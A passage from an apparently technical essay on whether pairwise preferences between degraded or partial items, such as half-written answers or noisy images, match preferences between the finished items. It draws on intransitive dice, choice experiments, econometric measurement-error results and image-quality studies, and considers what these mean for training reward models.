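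People's choices often fit this pattern. He and Natenzon describe a 1969 experiment in which Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan to pick the larger of two rectangles. Two of the rectangles had the same area but different shapes, and inmates comparing them chose each half the time. A third, slightly larger rectangle won 85% of its comparisons with the one of similar shape, but only 67% with the other. Strong transitivity would require it to win at least 85% against both. Female túngara frogs chose mating call B over A in 63% of trials, A over C in 84%, and B over C in 69%, which also satisfies the moderate form but not the strong one.

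Moderate transitivity is still much stricter than weak transitivity. If people choose A over B 95% of the time and B over C 95% of the time, the weak form would allow them to choose A over C only 51% of the time, while the moderate form requires at least 95%. But these guarantees assume that perceived quality follows a normal distribution, and the possible outcomes of a half-written answer may not follow one.

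### Partial items that beat each other in a circle

The quality of a partial item is a distribution over the qualities of the finished items it could lead to. Suppose that three openings, K, L and M, can each lead to three equally likely answers:

| Opening | Possible final scores | Mean | Win probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 2, 4, 9 | 5 | beats L with probability 5/9 |
| L | 1, 6, 8 | 5 | beats M with probability 5/9 |
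| M | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | beats K with probability 5/9 |

Each pair of openings has nine equally likely combinations of answers. K's 9 beats all three of L's scores, and its 2 and 4 each beat only the 1, for five wins. L's 8 beats all three of M's scores and its 6 beats two of them, also for five wins. M's 5 and 7 each beat K's 2 and 4, and its 3 beats only the 2, for five wins again.

The win probabilities therefore form a cycle, even though the nine finished answers have fixed scores from 1 to 9. A judge who always picked the higher-scoring answer would make no mistakes and never contradict an earlier choice, but the resulting clean labels would still favour K over L, L over M and M over K. Steinhaus and Trybuła showed in 1959 that independent random quantities can form such a cycle, as Conrey, Gabbard and colleagues (2013) recount in *Intransitive Dice*.

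The expected-value order can't cycle, because every opening has a single mean. The cycle in win probabilities doesn't depend on the means being equal, as they are here. Adding 0.4 to each of K's scores and 0.2 to each of L's changes none of the comparisons, but it raises their means to 5.4 and 5.2, while M's stays at 5. The expected-value order is then K, L, M, but M still beats K with probability 5/9.

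As with the earlier openings P and Q, the order by win probability differs from the order by mean because some of the distributions are lopsided. K usually does poorly but sometimes very well, while L usually does well but sometimes very badly.

No single score per opening can reproduce these win probabilities, since K's score would have to be above L's, L's above M's, and M's above K's. Rashid and colleagues' result on reward models trained on prefixes assumed that one score per prefix could express all the pairwise probabilities, so it does not cover cases like this one. The best Bradley–Terry fit here depends on which pairs were compared. With equal numbers of comparisons of each pair, it gives K, L and M the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. If the dataset contains only K–L and L–M pairs, it ranks K first and predicts that K beats M 61% of the time, when the true figure is 44%.

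A program that keeps the more probable winner of each comparison has a similar problem. If it compares K with L first and then the winner with M, it ends up with M. If it compares L with M first and then the winner with K, it ends up with K.

### How strong and how common cycles can be

A cycle needs fairly weak preferences. Vuksanovic and Hildebrand (2020), in *On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities*, give the exact condition for three items whose outcomes are independent and never tie. Let x be the smallest of the three win probabilities around the circle, and let the other two, y and z, be at least one half. Such a set of probabilities is possible if and only if

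x + yz ≤ 1.

For the openings above, the left side is 5/9 + 25/81, or about 0.86. If K beat L and L beat M, each 90% of the time, M could beat K at most 19% of the time, so there would be no cycle. A cycle is also impossible whenever two of the three probabilities exceed about 71%. The strongest possible cycle has all three probabilities equal to (√5 − 1)/2, or about 62%. This maximum rises to two thirds with four items and approaches three quarters as cycles get longer.

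The number of grades of quality also matters. When answers are only right or wrong, the win-probability order follows the success rate and can't cycle. Three grades, such as bad, fair and good, aren't enough either. In that case one partial item wins more often than it loses against another exactly when it has a higher value of

(1 − probability of bad) / (1 − probability of good),

and a single number can't produce a cycle. Four grades are enough. Conrey and colleagues list three four-sided dice with the faces 1, 1, 4, 4, then 1, 3, 3, 3, and finally 2, 2, 2, 4. Each die wins more often than it loses against the next, and the last does so against the first. Because of ties, two of the three winning probabilities are exactly one half. *Local fluctuations, majorization, and nontransitivity in cube tilings of ℤᵈ* (2026) constructs a cycle with equal means in which ties are possible and all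 three winning probabilities still exceed one half, though only just: they are 132, 131 and 129 chances out of 256.

How often cycles occur depends on how close the means are and on the range of values. Conrey and colleagues generated random 50-sided dice with face values from 1 to 50. When all the dice had the same total, and hence the same mean, about 24% of random triples formed a cycle. When the totals varied, three of 1,000 triples did. With 20-sided dice that had equal totals but no upper limit on face values, 13 of 1,000 triples formed a cycle.

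Half-written answers differ from random dice, but the comparison suggests that cycles could be common among openings that one generator writes for the same prompt, since these may well have similar expected quality, particularly early on. Such cycles would do little harm to a developer who wants the best average answer, because choosing between openings with nearly equal means hardly affects that average. But for a developer who wants to win head-to-head votes, there may be no best opening.

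### Can the judged order cycle?

People comparing degraded items may calculate neither means nor win probabilities. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes a reasonable rule that leads to cycles. An employer cares more about applicants' intelligence than their experience, but knows that intelligence scores are unreliable. The employer therefore picks the more intelligent applicant if the scores differ by more than some threshold, and the more experienced one otherwise. Tversky noted that this rule is especially appealing when the more important attribute is noisy.

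Suppose that degradation raises the rule's threshold, and that applicants 1, 2 and 3 have intelligence scores of 2, 3 and 4 and experience scores of 6, 4 and 2.

| Largest difference in intelligence that the employer ignores | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | 3 over 2, 2 over 1, 3 over 1 | A consistent ranking by intelligence |
| At least 1 but less than 2 | 1 over 2, 2 over 3, 3 over 1 | A cycle |
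| 2 or more | 1 over 2, 2 over 3, 1 over 3 | The opposite ranking, by experience |

A viewer might normally judge images on one attribute but switch to another when noise makes the first hard to compare. The clean images could then have a consistent order, the moderately noisy ones no consistent order, and the very noisy ones the reverse of the clean order.

Tversky tested the rule with five gambles, a to e. The chance of winning rose from 7/24 for a to 11/24 for e, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to judge. Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates for signs of the predicted pattern and tested the eight who showed them. Each of the eight made 20 choices per pair over five weekly sessions.

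Six of the eight participants violated weak transitivity, all in the predicted direction, and Tversky's statistical test rejected weak transitivity for five. Participant 1, for example, chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. In interviews afterwards, the participants were almost certain their preferences were transitive.

A second experiment used college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky selected 15 of 36 students based on an earlier session and found cycles in 31% of triples of applicants, compared with the 20% expected under weak transitivity.

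Tversky also made a comparison that is close to a test of degradation, showing 36 other students several sets of gambles. With the original set, 13 of them showed the cyclic pattern. Only 6 did when Tversky doubled the steps between the winning probabilities, which made the differences easier to see. The larger steps also widened the differences in expected value, so visibility may not fully explain the drop.

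Tversky also showed that a model that scores each item separately can't produce cycles, because if each item has its own value and people choose the higher one, their choices must be transitive. Cycles become possible when people compare the items attribute by attribute and weight large differences out of proportion to their size. Tversky expected people to compare this way more often when the display sets the attributes side by side, and to score items separately when they see one item at a time.

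### Changing minds or intransitive preferences?

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that violations of weak transitivity don't show that anyone has intransitive preferences. In their example, an adviser always chooses to meet a student at the nearest of three places, A, B or C. On Mondays the adviser's order of preference is A, B, C; on Wednesdays it is B, C, A; and on Fridays it is C, A, B. Over many weeks, the adviser chooses A over B two thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A. These totals form a cycle even though the adviser's preferences are consistent on any given day.

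There may also be no consistent ranking when researchers combine the choices of people with different tastes, as they do to build preference datasets. This is known in voting theory as the Condorcet paradox.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore propose a different test. If someone always has some consistent ranking in mind, though not always the same one, then for any three options

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

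The adviser passes because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. A person who chose x over y 90% of the time, y over z 90% of the time, and x over z only 70% of the time would satisfy weak transitivity but fail this test, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1.

When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's eight participants, six broke at least one of the inequalities, but only one by more than chance could explain. Participant 1 chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% and a over e 15%. Adding the first two proportions and subtracting the third gives 1.15, which is above the limit, but not convincingly so with only 20 choices per pair. They also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using three sets of gambles. Two of the 54 sets of choices showed significant violations, both from the same student. In a technical companion, *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative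 forced choice data* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2010), they recommend giving up weak transitivity as a test of whether individuals have transitive preferences.

Other researchers have reanalysed Tversky's data with conflicting results. According to Regenwetter and colleagues, Iverson and Falmagne corrected Tversky's statistical test in 1985 and found only one significant violation of weak transitivity. Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson reached the opposite conclusion with Bayesian methods in 2005, although they didn't consider that a person might switch between rankings that are each consistent. Ranyard, Montgomery, Luckman and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, combined Tversky's data with four replications and fitted models of how people might compare attributes. A model that violates weak transitivity fitted best for two thirds of the participants for whom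 the models made predictions. This makes it harder to attribute all of Tversky's cycles to chance, but the disputed data still come from small groups of people choosing between gambles that researchers designed to produce cycles.

### Lotteries built like half-finished answers

A lottery, like a partial item, has several possible outcomes, each with a known value. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed 11 sets of three lotteries using the Steinhaus–Trybuła cycle as a guide. They asked 100 University of Warwick students to choose between the lotteries in each pair, then rank the three in each set, and later repeat all the pairwise choices. Each student played one of their chosen lotteries for real money.

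In one set, lottery X paid £15, £15 or £3 with equal probability, Y always paid £10, and Z paid £27, £5 or £5. X beats Y with probability 2/3, Y beats Z with probability 2/3, and Z beats X with probability 5/9. About 59% of the students' answers to this set formed a cycle. The average over the other ten sets, excluding a control set, was 26.5%.

That average is weaker evidence than it looks, because people choosing at random would produce cycles 25% of the time. The better evidence is that students gave the same cycle both times in 117 of 1,000 cases, while random choice would produce about 31.

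Most of the cycles in students' choices went in the opposite direction to the win probabilities. In the set above, students chose Y over X 72% of the time, Z over Y 65% and X over Z 73%, so in every pair the majority preferred the lottery less likely to win. If people judged half-finished answers this way, their judgments and the win probabilities could both form cycles yet disagree on every pair.

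Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, used the repeated choices to separate intransitive preferences from mistakes. The model assumes that each student has one true pattern of preferences for each set of lotteries but sometimes makes errors, at a different rate for each pair. Birnbaum found convincing evidence of intransitive preferences in 3 of the 11 sets, always in the direction opposite to the win probabilities. On average over all sets, an estimated 18% of students had such preferences. The estimate was 51% for the set described above, but the model fitted that set poorly because many students who cycled the first time did not do so again after the ranking task.

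Birnbaum also points out that the inequalities of Regenwetter and colleagues can miss intransitive preferences. For example, a third of people might prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, another third might have the opposite preferences, and the rest might rank the items X, Y, Z. Their combined choices would favour X over Y, Y over Z and X over Z, each by two to one. These proportions satisfy all the inequalities, even though two thirds of the people have cyclic preferences.

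A cycle in the combined choices causes the same misfit in a reward model whether or not any individual is inconsistent. Bradley–Terry scores fitted to the students' choices between X, Y and Z predict shares of about 52%, 45% and 53%, but the actual shares were 72%, 65% and 73%. The remedy, however, depends on the cause. If the cycle comes from people or occasions with different but consistent rankings, separate scores for each group or occasion can reproduce it. If it comes from the way one person compares two items, the model has to take both items as input together.

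## What can be recovered when items or labels are measured with error?

Errors in the data, like cycles, can keep a reward model from matching people's choices. Degradation may give the judge a false impression of an item, or the recorded winner may be wrong. Economists who study discrete choice (how people pick one option from a small set) have worked out what each kind of error leaves intact, which is sometimes the order of two items and sometimes only the relative importance of the attributes behind that order.

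### What a majority reveals

Let V be the first item's lead over the second, found by multiplying its lead on each attribute by the weight people give that attribute and adding up the results. A judge picks the first item if V + u is above zero, where u is the judge's error on that occasion. The Bradley–Terry model and Thurstone's model each assume a particular distribution for u. Manski (1975), in *Maximum score estimation of the stochastic utility model of choice*, needed much less. If u has a median of zero for every pair, then

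V > 0 exactly when P(first over second) > ½.

When V is positive, the judge picks the wrong item only if u falls below −V, which happens less than half the time. The spread of u can differ from pair to pair, and its distribution can have any shape as long as the median is zero. This extends the earlier result that a wider normal spread can't reverse a preference.

Manski's method looks for the attribute weights that put the recorded winner ahead in as many pairs as possible. Manski and Thompson (1985) explain what it can recover in *Operational Characteristics of Maximum Score Estimation*. Doubling every weight changes no winner, so the data can reveal the weights only up to a common multiple. It also helps if at least one attribute varies continuously, because near-ties determine the weights most precisely. The number of correctly ordered pairs changes in jumps as the weights change, so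 gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network, can't maximize it directly.

The guarantee covers the order within each pair, but not a ranking of items by how often they beat a common rival. In one of Manski and Thompson's simulations, an option of value 1 + z competes with a rival of value zero, and the spread of the error grows in proportion to e^(z−1). Their settings imply these win rates:

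| z | Value of the option | Share preferring it to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 86% |
| 0 | 1 | 90% |
| 1 | 2 | 84% |
| 3 | 4 | 61% |

All four options beat the rival, as they should, but ranking them by win rate would put the most valuable one last. A developer who ranked noisy images by how often each beat a reference image could make the same mistake if noise made some images much harder to judge than others.

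The earlier openings P and Q don't meet the condition. P's average lead over Q is −0.4, but its median lead is +2, so the majority prefers P.

For degraded items, the condition requires that in each pair the errors favour the clean winner as often as the clean loser. Attributes that fade at different rates violate it, because they shift every judgement of a given pair in the same direction. In the earlier example of layout and detail, A's lead fell from 0.5 to −0.27 at t = 1, so the error has a median of −0.77. Collecting more judgements would only strengthen the evidence for B, the clean loser. For a single pair, assuming that the error has a median of zero comes close to assuming that the order survives.

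### Why estimated weights shrink

Most researchers instead fit a logit or probit model, which applies the Bradley–Terry or Thurstone formula, respectively, to items described by their attributes. These models also estimate the size of the weights, but only relative to the spread of the error. Suppose the true weights are 3 for layout and 1.5 for detail, and the error has a spread of 1. If noise adds an independent error that doubles the total spread, the estimated weights fall to 1.5 and 0.75. Layout still counts twice as much as detail and every pair keeps its order, but the predicted choice probabilities are closer to 50%.

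Yatchew and Griliches (1985), in *Specification Error in Probit Models*, derived this kind of shrinkage for attributes missing from the data. Leaving out an attribute shrinks the weights on the others, even if it is unrelated to the other attributes, because its influence becomes part of the error. They also showed that the estimates are wrong when the spread of the error differs between items. Multiplying all the weights by the same number may then not restore their true values, and the fitted model can put items in the wrong order.

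Errors in the measured attributes cause additional shrinkage. In ordinary linear regression with one attribute, the estimated weight equals the true weight times the attribute's *reliability*, the share of the variation in the measurements that reflects real differences. Hausman (2001), in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, calls the resulting underestimate the "iron law of econometrics". Edgerton and Jochumzen (2003), in *Estimation in Binary Choice Models with Measurement Errors*, simulated the same problem for choices. With a true weight of 1 and 10,000 choices per run, a standard probit model gave these average estimates:

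| Reliability | Weight expected in linear regression | Weight estimated by probit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Probit loses more because measurement error also adds to the spread of the judgement error, which reduces every estimated weight. Edgerton and Jochumzen saw this in a second simulation, where error in one attribute lowered the estimated weight of another, perfectly measured attribute by about 25%.

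It follows that one can't compare weights directly across noise levels. Suppose the estimated weight of layout is 1.5 at a low noise level and 0.5 at a high one. Viewers may care less about layout in very noisy images, or they may care just as much but judge it less consistently. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, explain that a logit model estimates only the product of preference and scale, where

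scale = π / √(6 × variance of the error).

Ratios of weights avoid this problem. If the weight of detail also falls by two thirds, a wider spread is enough to explain both changes. If it falls by nine tenths, the relative importance of the two attributes has changed, and the order of some pairs may have changed too.

Swait and Louviere proposed a formal version of this comparison in 1993. The researcher fits the two sets of choices separately, then fits them together with the same weights and one free scale factor. If the joint model fits about as well, the researcher concludes that only the scale differs. But Davis and colleagues show that this conclusion can be wrong. In 5,000 simulated datasets, they combined a group that had real preferences with one that chose at random. A scale factor near zero turns any set of weights into random choice, so a researcher using the test can wrongly conclude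 that both groups have the same preferences. Judgements of very noisy images can be misread in the same way, since people who can see almost nothing will also choose nearly at random.

### Attributes with unequal reliability

When some attributes are more reliable than others, the best available guess about two items can reverse their true order. Let xₖ be an item's true value on attribute k, and mₖ = xₖ + eₖ the reading that someone gets from the degraded item. Suppose the true values and the errors are independent, normally distributed and centred on zero. The reliability of attribute k is

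rₖ = variance of xₖ / (variance of xₖ + variance of eₖ).

The best guess about xₖ is the reading times a constant, and that constant is the covariance of xₖ and mₖ divided by the variance of mₖ. The covariance is just the variance of xₖ, since the error is independent of it, so the constant is rₖ. If people give attribute k the weight wₖ, then

best guess of clean value = w₁r₁m₁ + w₂r₂m₂ + …

This step needs the attributes to be independent of one another, so that a reading of one tells nothing about the rest.

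Suppose image A scores 0 for layout and 3 for detail, while image B scores 2 for layout and 0.5 for detail. If both attributes have a weight of 1, A leads by 3 to 2.5. Now suppose noise reduces the reliability of layout readings to 0.9 and of detail readings to 0.4, but the readings happen to equal the true values. The best guess is then 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for A and 0.9 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 2.0 for B, so B leads. A careful judge can't know that A's high detail reading is accurate, and discounts it because most such readings are partly luck.

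With these images, A stays ahead as long as the reliability of detail is more than 0.8 times that of layout. If the two reliabilities are equal, all the guesses shrink by the same proportion, so their order can't change.

The readings will usually differ from the true values, so judges will sometimes disagree. If true layout and detail each have a variance of 1 across images, someone who took the readings at face value would pick A 61% of the time, while someone who discounted them by reliability would pick A only 16% of the time. Discounting is still the better policy because, over random pairs from the same population, it agrees with the clean order 80% of the time, compared with 77% for taking readings at face value. The order based on best guesses makes the best possible use of the readings and still has a flip rate of 20%.

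A reward model trained on noisy images with inherited labels will tend to learn this discounting, because doing so helps it predict the clean labels. Edgerton and Jochumzen's formulas show that a probit model fitted to such data gives each attribute a weight proportional to wₖrₖ. The model then scores B above A, and adding more pairs of the same kind doesn't change this.

Researchers can undo the shrinkage if they know the reliabilities. When the true weight was 1 and the reliability was 0.5, Edgerton and Jochumzen's corrected estimator gave an average weight of 1.00 with 10,000 choices, 1.03 with 1,000, and 1.13 with 100. About 8% of the runs with 100 choices produced no usable estimate. Economists usually have to borrow reliabilities from other surveys, but a developer who added the noise can estimate them by measuring an attribute on both the clean and the noisy images.

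The corrected weights describe what people value in clean images. They don't restore the information that a noisy image has lost, and they aren't the best weights for ranking noisy images. Applying them to the raw readings treats those readings as if they had no error. In the example, this gave the right answer 77% of the time instead of 80%.

Two of the assumptions matter for real images. If the attributes have nonzero averages, each guess moves towards the average instead of zero. This doesn't affect the comparison when both items come from the same population. But if a judge knows that one image comes from a generator that produces better detail on average, identical readings can lead to different guesses.

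Attributes may also be correlated. Suppose layout and detail have a correlation of 0.5, layout is perfectly visible, and detail has a reliability of 0.4. Layout then helps to predict the detail that the judge can't see, so its weight in the best guess rises from 1 to 1.33, while the weight of the detail reading falls from 0.4 to 0.33. Someone who looked only at the fitted weights could conclude that people care four times as much about layout as about detail, even though they care equally about both.

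### Labels that are sometimes wrong

So far, the error has been in the items. Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton (1998), in *Misclassification of the dependent variable in a discrete-response setting*, studied errors in the recorded outcome. Let F be the true probability that the outcome is 1, for example that people prefer the first item. Let α₀ be the chance that a true 0 goes into the data as a 1, and α₁ the chance that a true 1 goes in as a 0. The recorded 1s consist of true 1s with a correct label and true 0s with a wrong one, so

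P(label = 1) = (1 − α₁)F + α₀(1 − F) = α₀ + (1 − α₀ − α₁)F.

If α₀ + α₁ is less than 1, the recorded probability rises whenever the true probability rises, so ranking pairs by how often the label favours the first item gives the same order as ranking them by the true probability. If the sum is exactly 1, the labels carry no information, and if it is above 1, they reverse the ranking.

Labeling errors can still make a majority look like a minority, or the reverse. When F is one half, the recorded probability is ½ + (α₀ − α₁)/2, which equals one half only if the two error rates are the same. Hausman describes survey data on whether workers had changed jobs, where an estimated 6% of those who stayed and 31% of those who moved were mislabeled. Among workers with a 50% chance of having moved, only 37.5% would be recorded as movers. A recorded share of 45% would correspond to a true share of about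 62%. The ranking of workers by their chance of having moved survives, but a 50% cut-off applied to the recorded shares would misclassify every group with a true share between 50% and 70% as mostly stayers.

For inherited labels, the judged order of the degraded items serves as the truth and the clean label as the error-prone record. If the dataset lists the two items in random order, neither position is more prone to error and α₀ = α₁. A flip rate of 12% then turns a true preference of 60% into a recorded one of about 58%, and the recorded majority stays correct as long as the flip rate is below 50%.

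A fixed listing order can remove this protection. Suppose every pair lists the image with finer detail first, and noise mostly hurts that image. Some first-listed images that won when clean would lose when noisy, so α₀ might be 30% and α₁ only 5%. Support for the first image would then fall from 60% when both images were clean to 44% when both were noisy.

Random listing doesn't help if the chance of a wrong label depends on the items themselves. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs the clean winner won on layout 880 times and on detail 120 times, and that at some noise level the first group keeps its order while the second reverses completely. The overall flip rate is only 12%, but within the second group both error rates are 100%, so α₀ + α₁ = 2 and every label is wrong. Collecting more labels would reproduce the same 120 errors. The condition α₀ + α₁ < 1 has to hold for each kind of pair, which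 an average over the dataset can't establish.

The error rate can depend on the items to some extent. Hausman describes a more general condition: a higher true value must still make higher recorded values more likely. For pairs, this allows close contests to have more wrong labels than lopsided ones. If 30% of labels are wrong when F is 55%, and 5% when F is 95%, the recorded probabilities are 52% and about 91%, still in the right order.

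Even harmless-looking errors affect the size of the weights. Hausman reports simulations in which mislabeling as few as 2% of outcomes biased the weights considerably. When a model ignores errors, a wrong label on a pair with a clear winner counts as very strong evidence, and fitting the model shrinks the weights to make that label less improbable.

Correcting for random errors can increase bias if the errors aren't random. In *Misclassification in binary choice models*, Meyer and Mittag (2017) derived the bias when wrong answers are related to the attributes in the model. In most situations, the bias still pulled the weights towards zero, but wrongly assuming that the errors were unrelated to the attributes increased the bias for every estimator they examined. A developer who estimates one flip rate per noise level and uses it to correct all labels makes the same assumption, and there is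 good reason to doubt that assumption when attributes fade.

### Averages that depend on the scale

Even if every label is correct, the labels may not show which of two groups has the higher average. Surveys of happiness often ask people whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. Researchers then assign numbers to the answers, or fit a normal distribution to them, and compare the averages of two groups. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, show that the standard models can't establish which group is happier on average unless the spread of happiness is exactly the same in both groups.

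For example, suppose fitted happiness H is normally distributed in two groups, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 in group 1, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5 in group 2. Group 1 has the higher mean. But the survey records only which answer each person chose, so the responses would be the same if true happiness were e^H and the boundaries between answers moved to match. When H is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean of e^H is e^(μ + σ²/2), which is 2.72 for group 1 and 3.08 for group 2. On this scale group 2 has the higher mean, because the scale stretches differences at the top and group 2 has more very happy people.

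Bond and Lang tested nine prominent areas of happiness research. In all nine, the data failed to meet the conditions for ranking the groups without assuming a scale, and plausible changes of scale reversed the standard results.

An opening that could lead to many different answers resembles a group of people with different levels of happiness. Pairwise labels record which answer is better but not by how much, so ranking two openings by expected value generally depends on the assumed scale, while ranking them by win probability doesn't. But if one opening is at least as likely as the other to exceed any given quality level, its expected value is at least as high on every scale. When answers are only right or wrong, one of the two openings always meets this condition.

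### What response times add

Response times can provide some of the missing information about strength, because people tend to decide faster when they have a stronger preference. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) used this pattern to infer preferences without assuming any particular distribution of errors. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) extended the method to preferences that may form cycles.

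The method needs many choices by the same person between the same two options, x and y. It infers a preference for x if, for every possible deadline, the person chose x before the deadline at least as often as y. A majority for x isn't enough, because the y choices might be faster.

To see why this works, let L be the strength of the person's feeling in favour of x on a given occasion, with negative values favouring y. L varies around a mean, and the sign of that mean is the true preference. If stronger feelings always produce faster choices, the choices made before a deadline are those in which L is above some level s or below −s. The test therefore checks that P(L > s) is at least as large as P(L < −s) for every s. The mean of L is

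∫₀^∞ [ P(L > s) − P(L < −s) ] ds,

so it can't be negative if the test is passed. This holds even for lopsided errors, which can mislead a simple majority. If L were +2 in 60% of choices and −4 in the rest, as with P and Q, the y choices would all come first. The person would choose x more often overall, but the method would correctly decline to infer a preference for it.

This also answers part of Bond and Lang's objection. Stretching the scale of L doesn't change the test's result, provided the stretch treats preferences for x and for y alike. However, the test applies to repeated choices between two options, and doesn't by itself make the average happiness of two groups comparable.

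Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used the method to revisit the dispute over whether cyclic choices reflect cyclic preferences or just errors. They analysed two existing experiments in which people chose between lotteries:

| | Davis-Stober and colleagues (2015) | Kalenscher and colleagues (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 60 | 30 |
| Choices per participant | 960 | 200 |
| Choice pairs for which the method inferred a preference | 57% | 77% |
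| Loops of options with every preference inferred | 21% | 54% |
| Share of those loops that were truly cyclic | 19% | 14% |

A loop is any sequence of options that returns to its starting point, such as A, B, C and back to A. The 19% and 14% are averages across participants, and they cover only loops in which the method could infer every preference, not all loops or all the cyclic choices that people made. Multiplying the last two rows gives a rough lower estimate of 4% of all loops in the first experiment and 7 or 8% in the second. Individual participants' shares ranged from 2% to 40% in the first experiment and from 0 to 50% in the second.

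A simpler check, based on response times, also suggests that errors did not cause most violations of weak stochastic transitivity. If they had, the loops should usually have included at least one slow, difficult choice. But in 54% of the violations in the first experiment and 90% in the second, every choice in the loop was faster than the participant's median.

The method also addresses the objection from Regenwetter and colleagues that people may switch between consistent rankings. In their example of the adviser whose choices of meeting place formed a cycle, A and B were next to each other in the ranking on days when the adviser chose A over B, but B ranked first and A last on days when the adviser chose B. If the places are evenly spaced in value, the B choices reflect a preference twice as strong and should be faster. The test therefore shows no preference for A over B, and no cycle.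 More generally, if each day's preferences come from differences in value, the average differences between each option and the next add up to zero around a loop, so they can't all favour the next option.

This is stronger evidence for truly cyclic preferences than choice shares alone, but only if response time measures strength of preference equally well for both options. That may not be true of noisy images. Viewers might grasp the layout at a glance but need longer to make out the detail. Choices based on layout would then be fast even when the preference was weak, and the method could infer a preference for the image with the better layout when viewers on average preferred the other.

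## Do people rank degraded items as they rank the originals?

The most direct experiment would ask people which of two finished images they prefer, add noise to both, and ask again. None of the studies described here does this with the noisy images inside an image generator, or with answers cut off partway. Some researchers have had language models judge unfinished answers in place of people, which is weaker evidence about human preferences. Psychologists, engineers and marketing researchers have instead tested how people judge faces with parts missing, short excerpts of music, fragments of behaviour and product descriptions with gaps. Only some of these studies recorded which item people preferred. Others report average ratings, which can rise or fall without changing how the items rank.

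### Making faults easier to see

Engineers who test image compression often need to rank images whose faults are almost invisible. One solution is to exaggerate the faults and assume that the ranking stays the same. This is degradation in reverse, because it makes the differences between the images easier to see.

Men, Lin and colleagues (2021) developed the method in *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons*. Viewers see two distorted versions of an image alongside the original and pick the more distorted one. To "boost" the comparison, the program enlarges the images, amplifies their differences from the original, or makes each version flicker against the original. Thurstone's model then converts the choices into a scale whose unit is the just noticeable difference (JND), the gap at which 75% of judgements are correct.

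Boosting greatly reduces the number of judgements needed. At a gap of 0.2 JND, 55% of judgements should be correct by Thurstone's formula, and it takes about 230 judgements for the majority to be right 95% of the time. If boosting doubles the gap, the share of correct judgements rises to 61% and fewer than 60 judgements are enough.

The JPEG committee, which sets standards for image compression, built the method into a test procedure called AIC-3. *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (2025) explains that the procedure adds plain comparisons, without boosting. In *Fine-grained subjective visual quality assessment for high-fidelity compressed images*, Testolina, Jenadeleh and colleagues (2024) used these to check the boosted results. They compressed five photographs with five compression methods at ten strengths each, producing 250 images, and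 collected about 440,000 responses from online workers. In the plain version, viewers held down a button to switch between each compressed image and the original.

Testolina and colleagues measured order directly by having people choose between images. Impairments were about twice as large on the boosted scale as on the plain one. After rescaling, the plain values generally fell within the 95% confidence intervals of the boosted ones. But the rescaling was fitted to those same plain values, so this is not an independent test. Each combination of photograph and compression method had its own curve, with two adjustable constants fitted to the plain values of only five compressed images.

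The result is most convincing for images that differ only in how strongly one method compressed them, though their order was hardly in doubt because stronger compression usually looks worse. It is less convincing for images from different compression methods, because the best rescaling depended on both the photograph and the method. As an invented example, suppose boosting multiplies visible damage by 2.5 for one method and by 1.8 for another. An image with 1 JND of damage from the first method would then score 2.5, while one with 1.2 JND from the second would score 2.16, so boosting would reverse their order. Testolina and colleagues don't report how many such pairs changed places.

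### Photographs with parts missing

Removing part of a photograph can make its subject look better. Orghian and Hidalgo (2020), in *Humans judge faces in incomplete photographs as physically more attractive*, ran seven online experiments, most of them with the same 96 faces. In the first, 420 people rated the faces from 1 to 10. Each person saw only one kind of photograph:

| Photographs | Average attractiveness |
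|---|---|
| Original | 4.81 |
| Reduced to a small size | 5.06 |
| Blurred | 5.27 |
| Only the left third of the face | 5.73 |

Blurring and shrinking can hide wrinkles and pimples, so the second experiment removed 150 of the 400 squares in each photograph at random. Ratings of faces still rose, by 2.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. But with squares missing, people rated dogs 4.0 points lower and flowers 3.8 points lower, and ratings of landscapes did not change significantly.

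An equal gain for every face would leave their order unchanged, but faces that other participants had judged unusual gained 5.4 points, while typical ones gained 2.2. Orghian and Hidalgo suggest that viewers fill the gaps with features from a typical face, which people tend to find attractive. A face with unusual features then has more to gain. In line with this, the effect disappeared when they showed the faces upside down, which makes it harder to perceive a face as a whole. *Incomplete faces are completed using a more average face* pursues the same explanation.

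The typical faces were ahead of the unusual faces by 13.4 points in the original photographs and by 10.2 in the incomplete versions, so the order of the two groups stayed the same. But an unusual face with an average gain would overtake a typical one that had started less than 3.2 points ahead.

Orghian and Hidalgo report average ratings, not how often two faces changed places, but their figures allow an estimate. In the second experiment, average ratings had a standard deviation of 11.42 across the original faces and 10.34 across the incomplete ones. The change from one to the other had a standard deviation of about 3.9, which is its standard error of 0.40 times the square root of 96. The correlation between the two sets of ratings is therefore

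(11.42² + 10.34² − 3.9²) / (2 × 11.42 × 10.34) ≈ 0.94.

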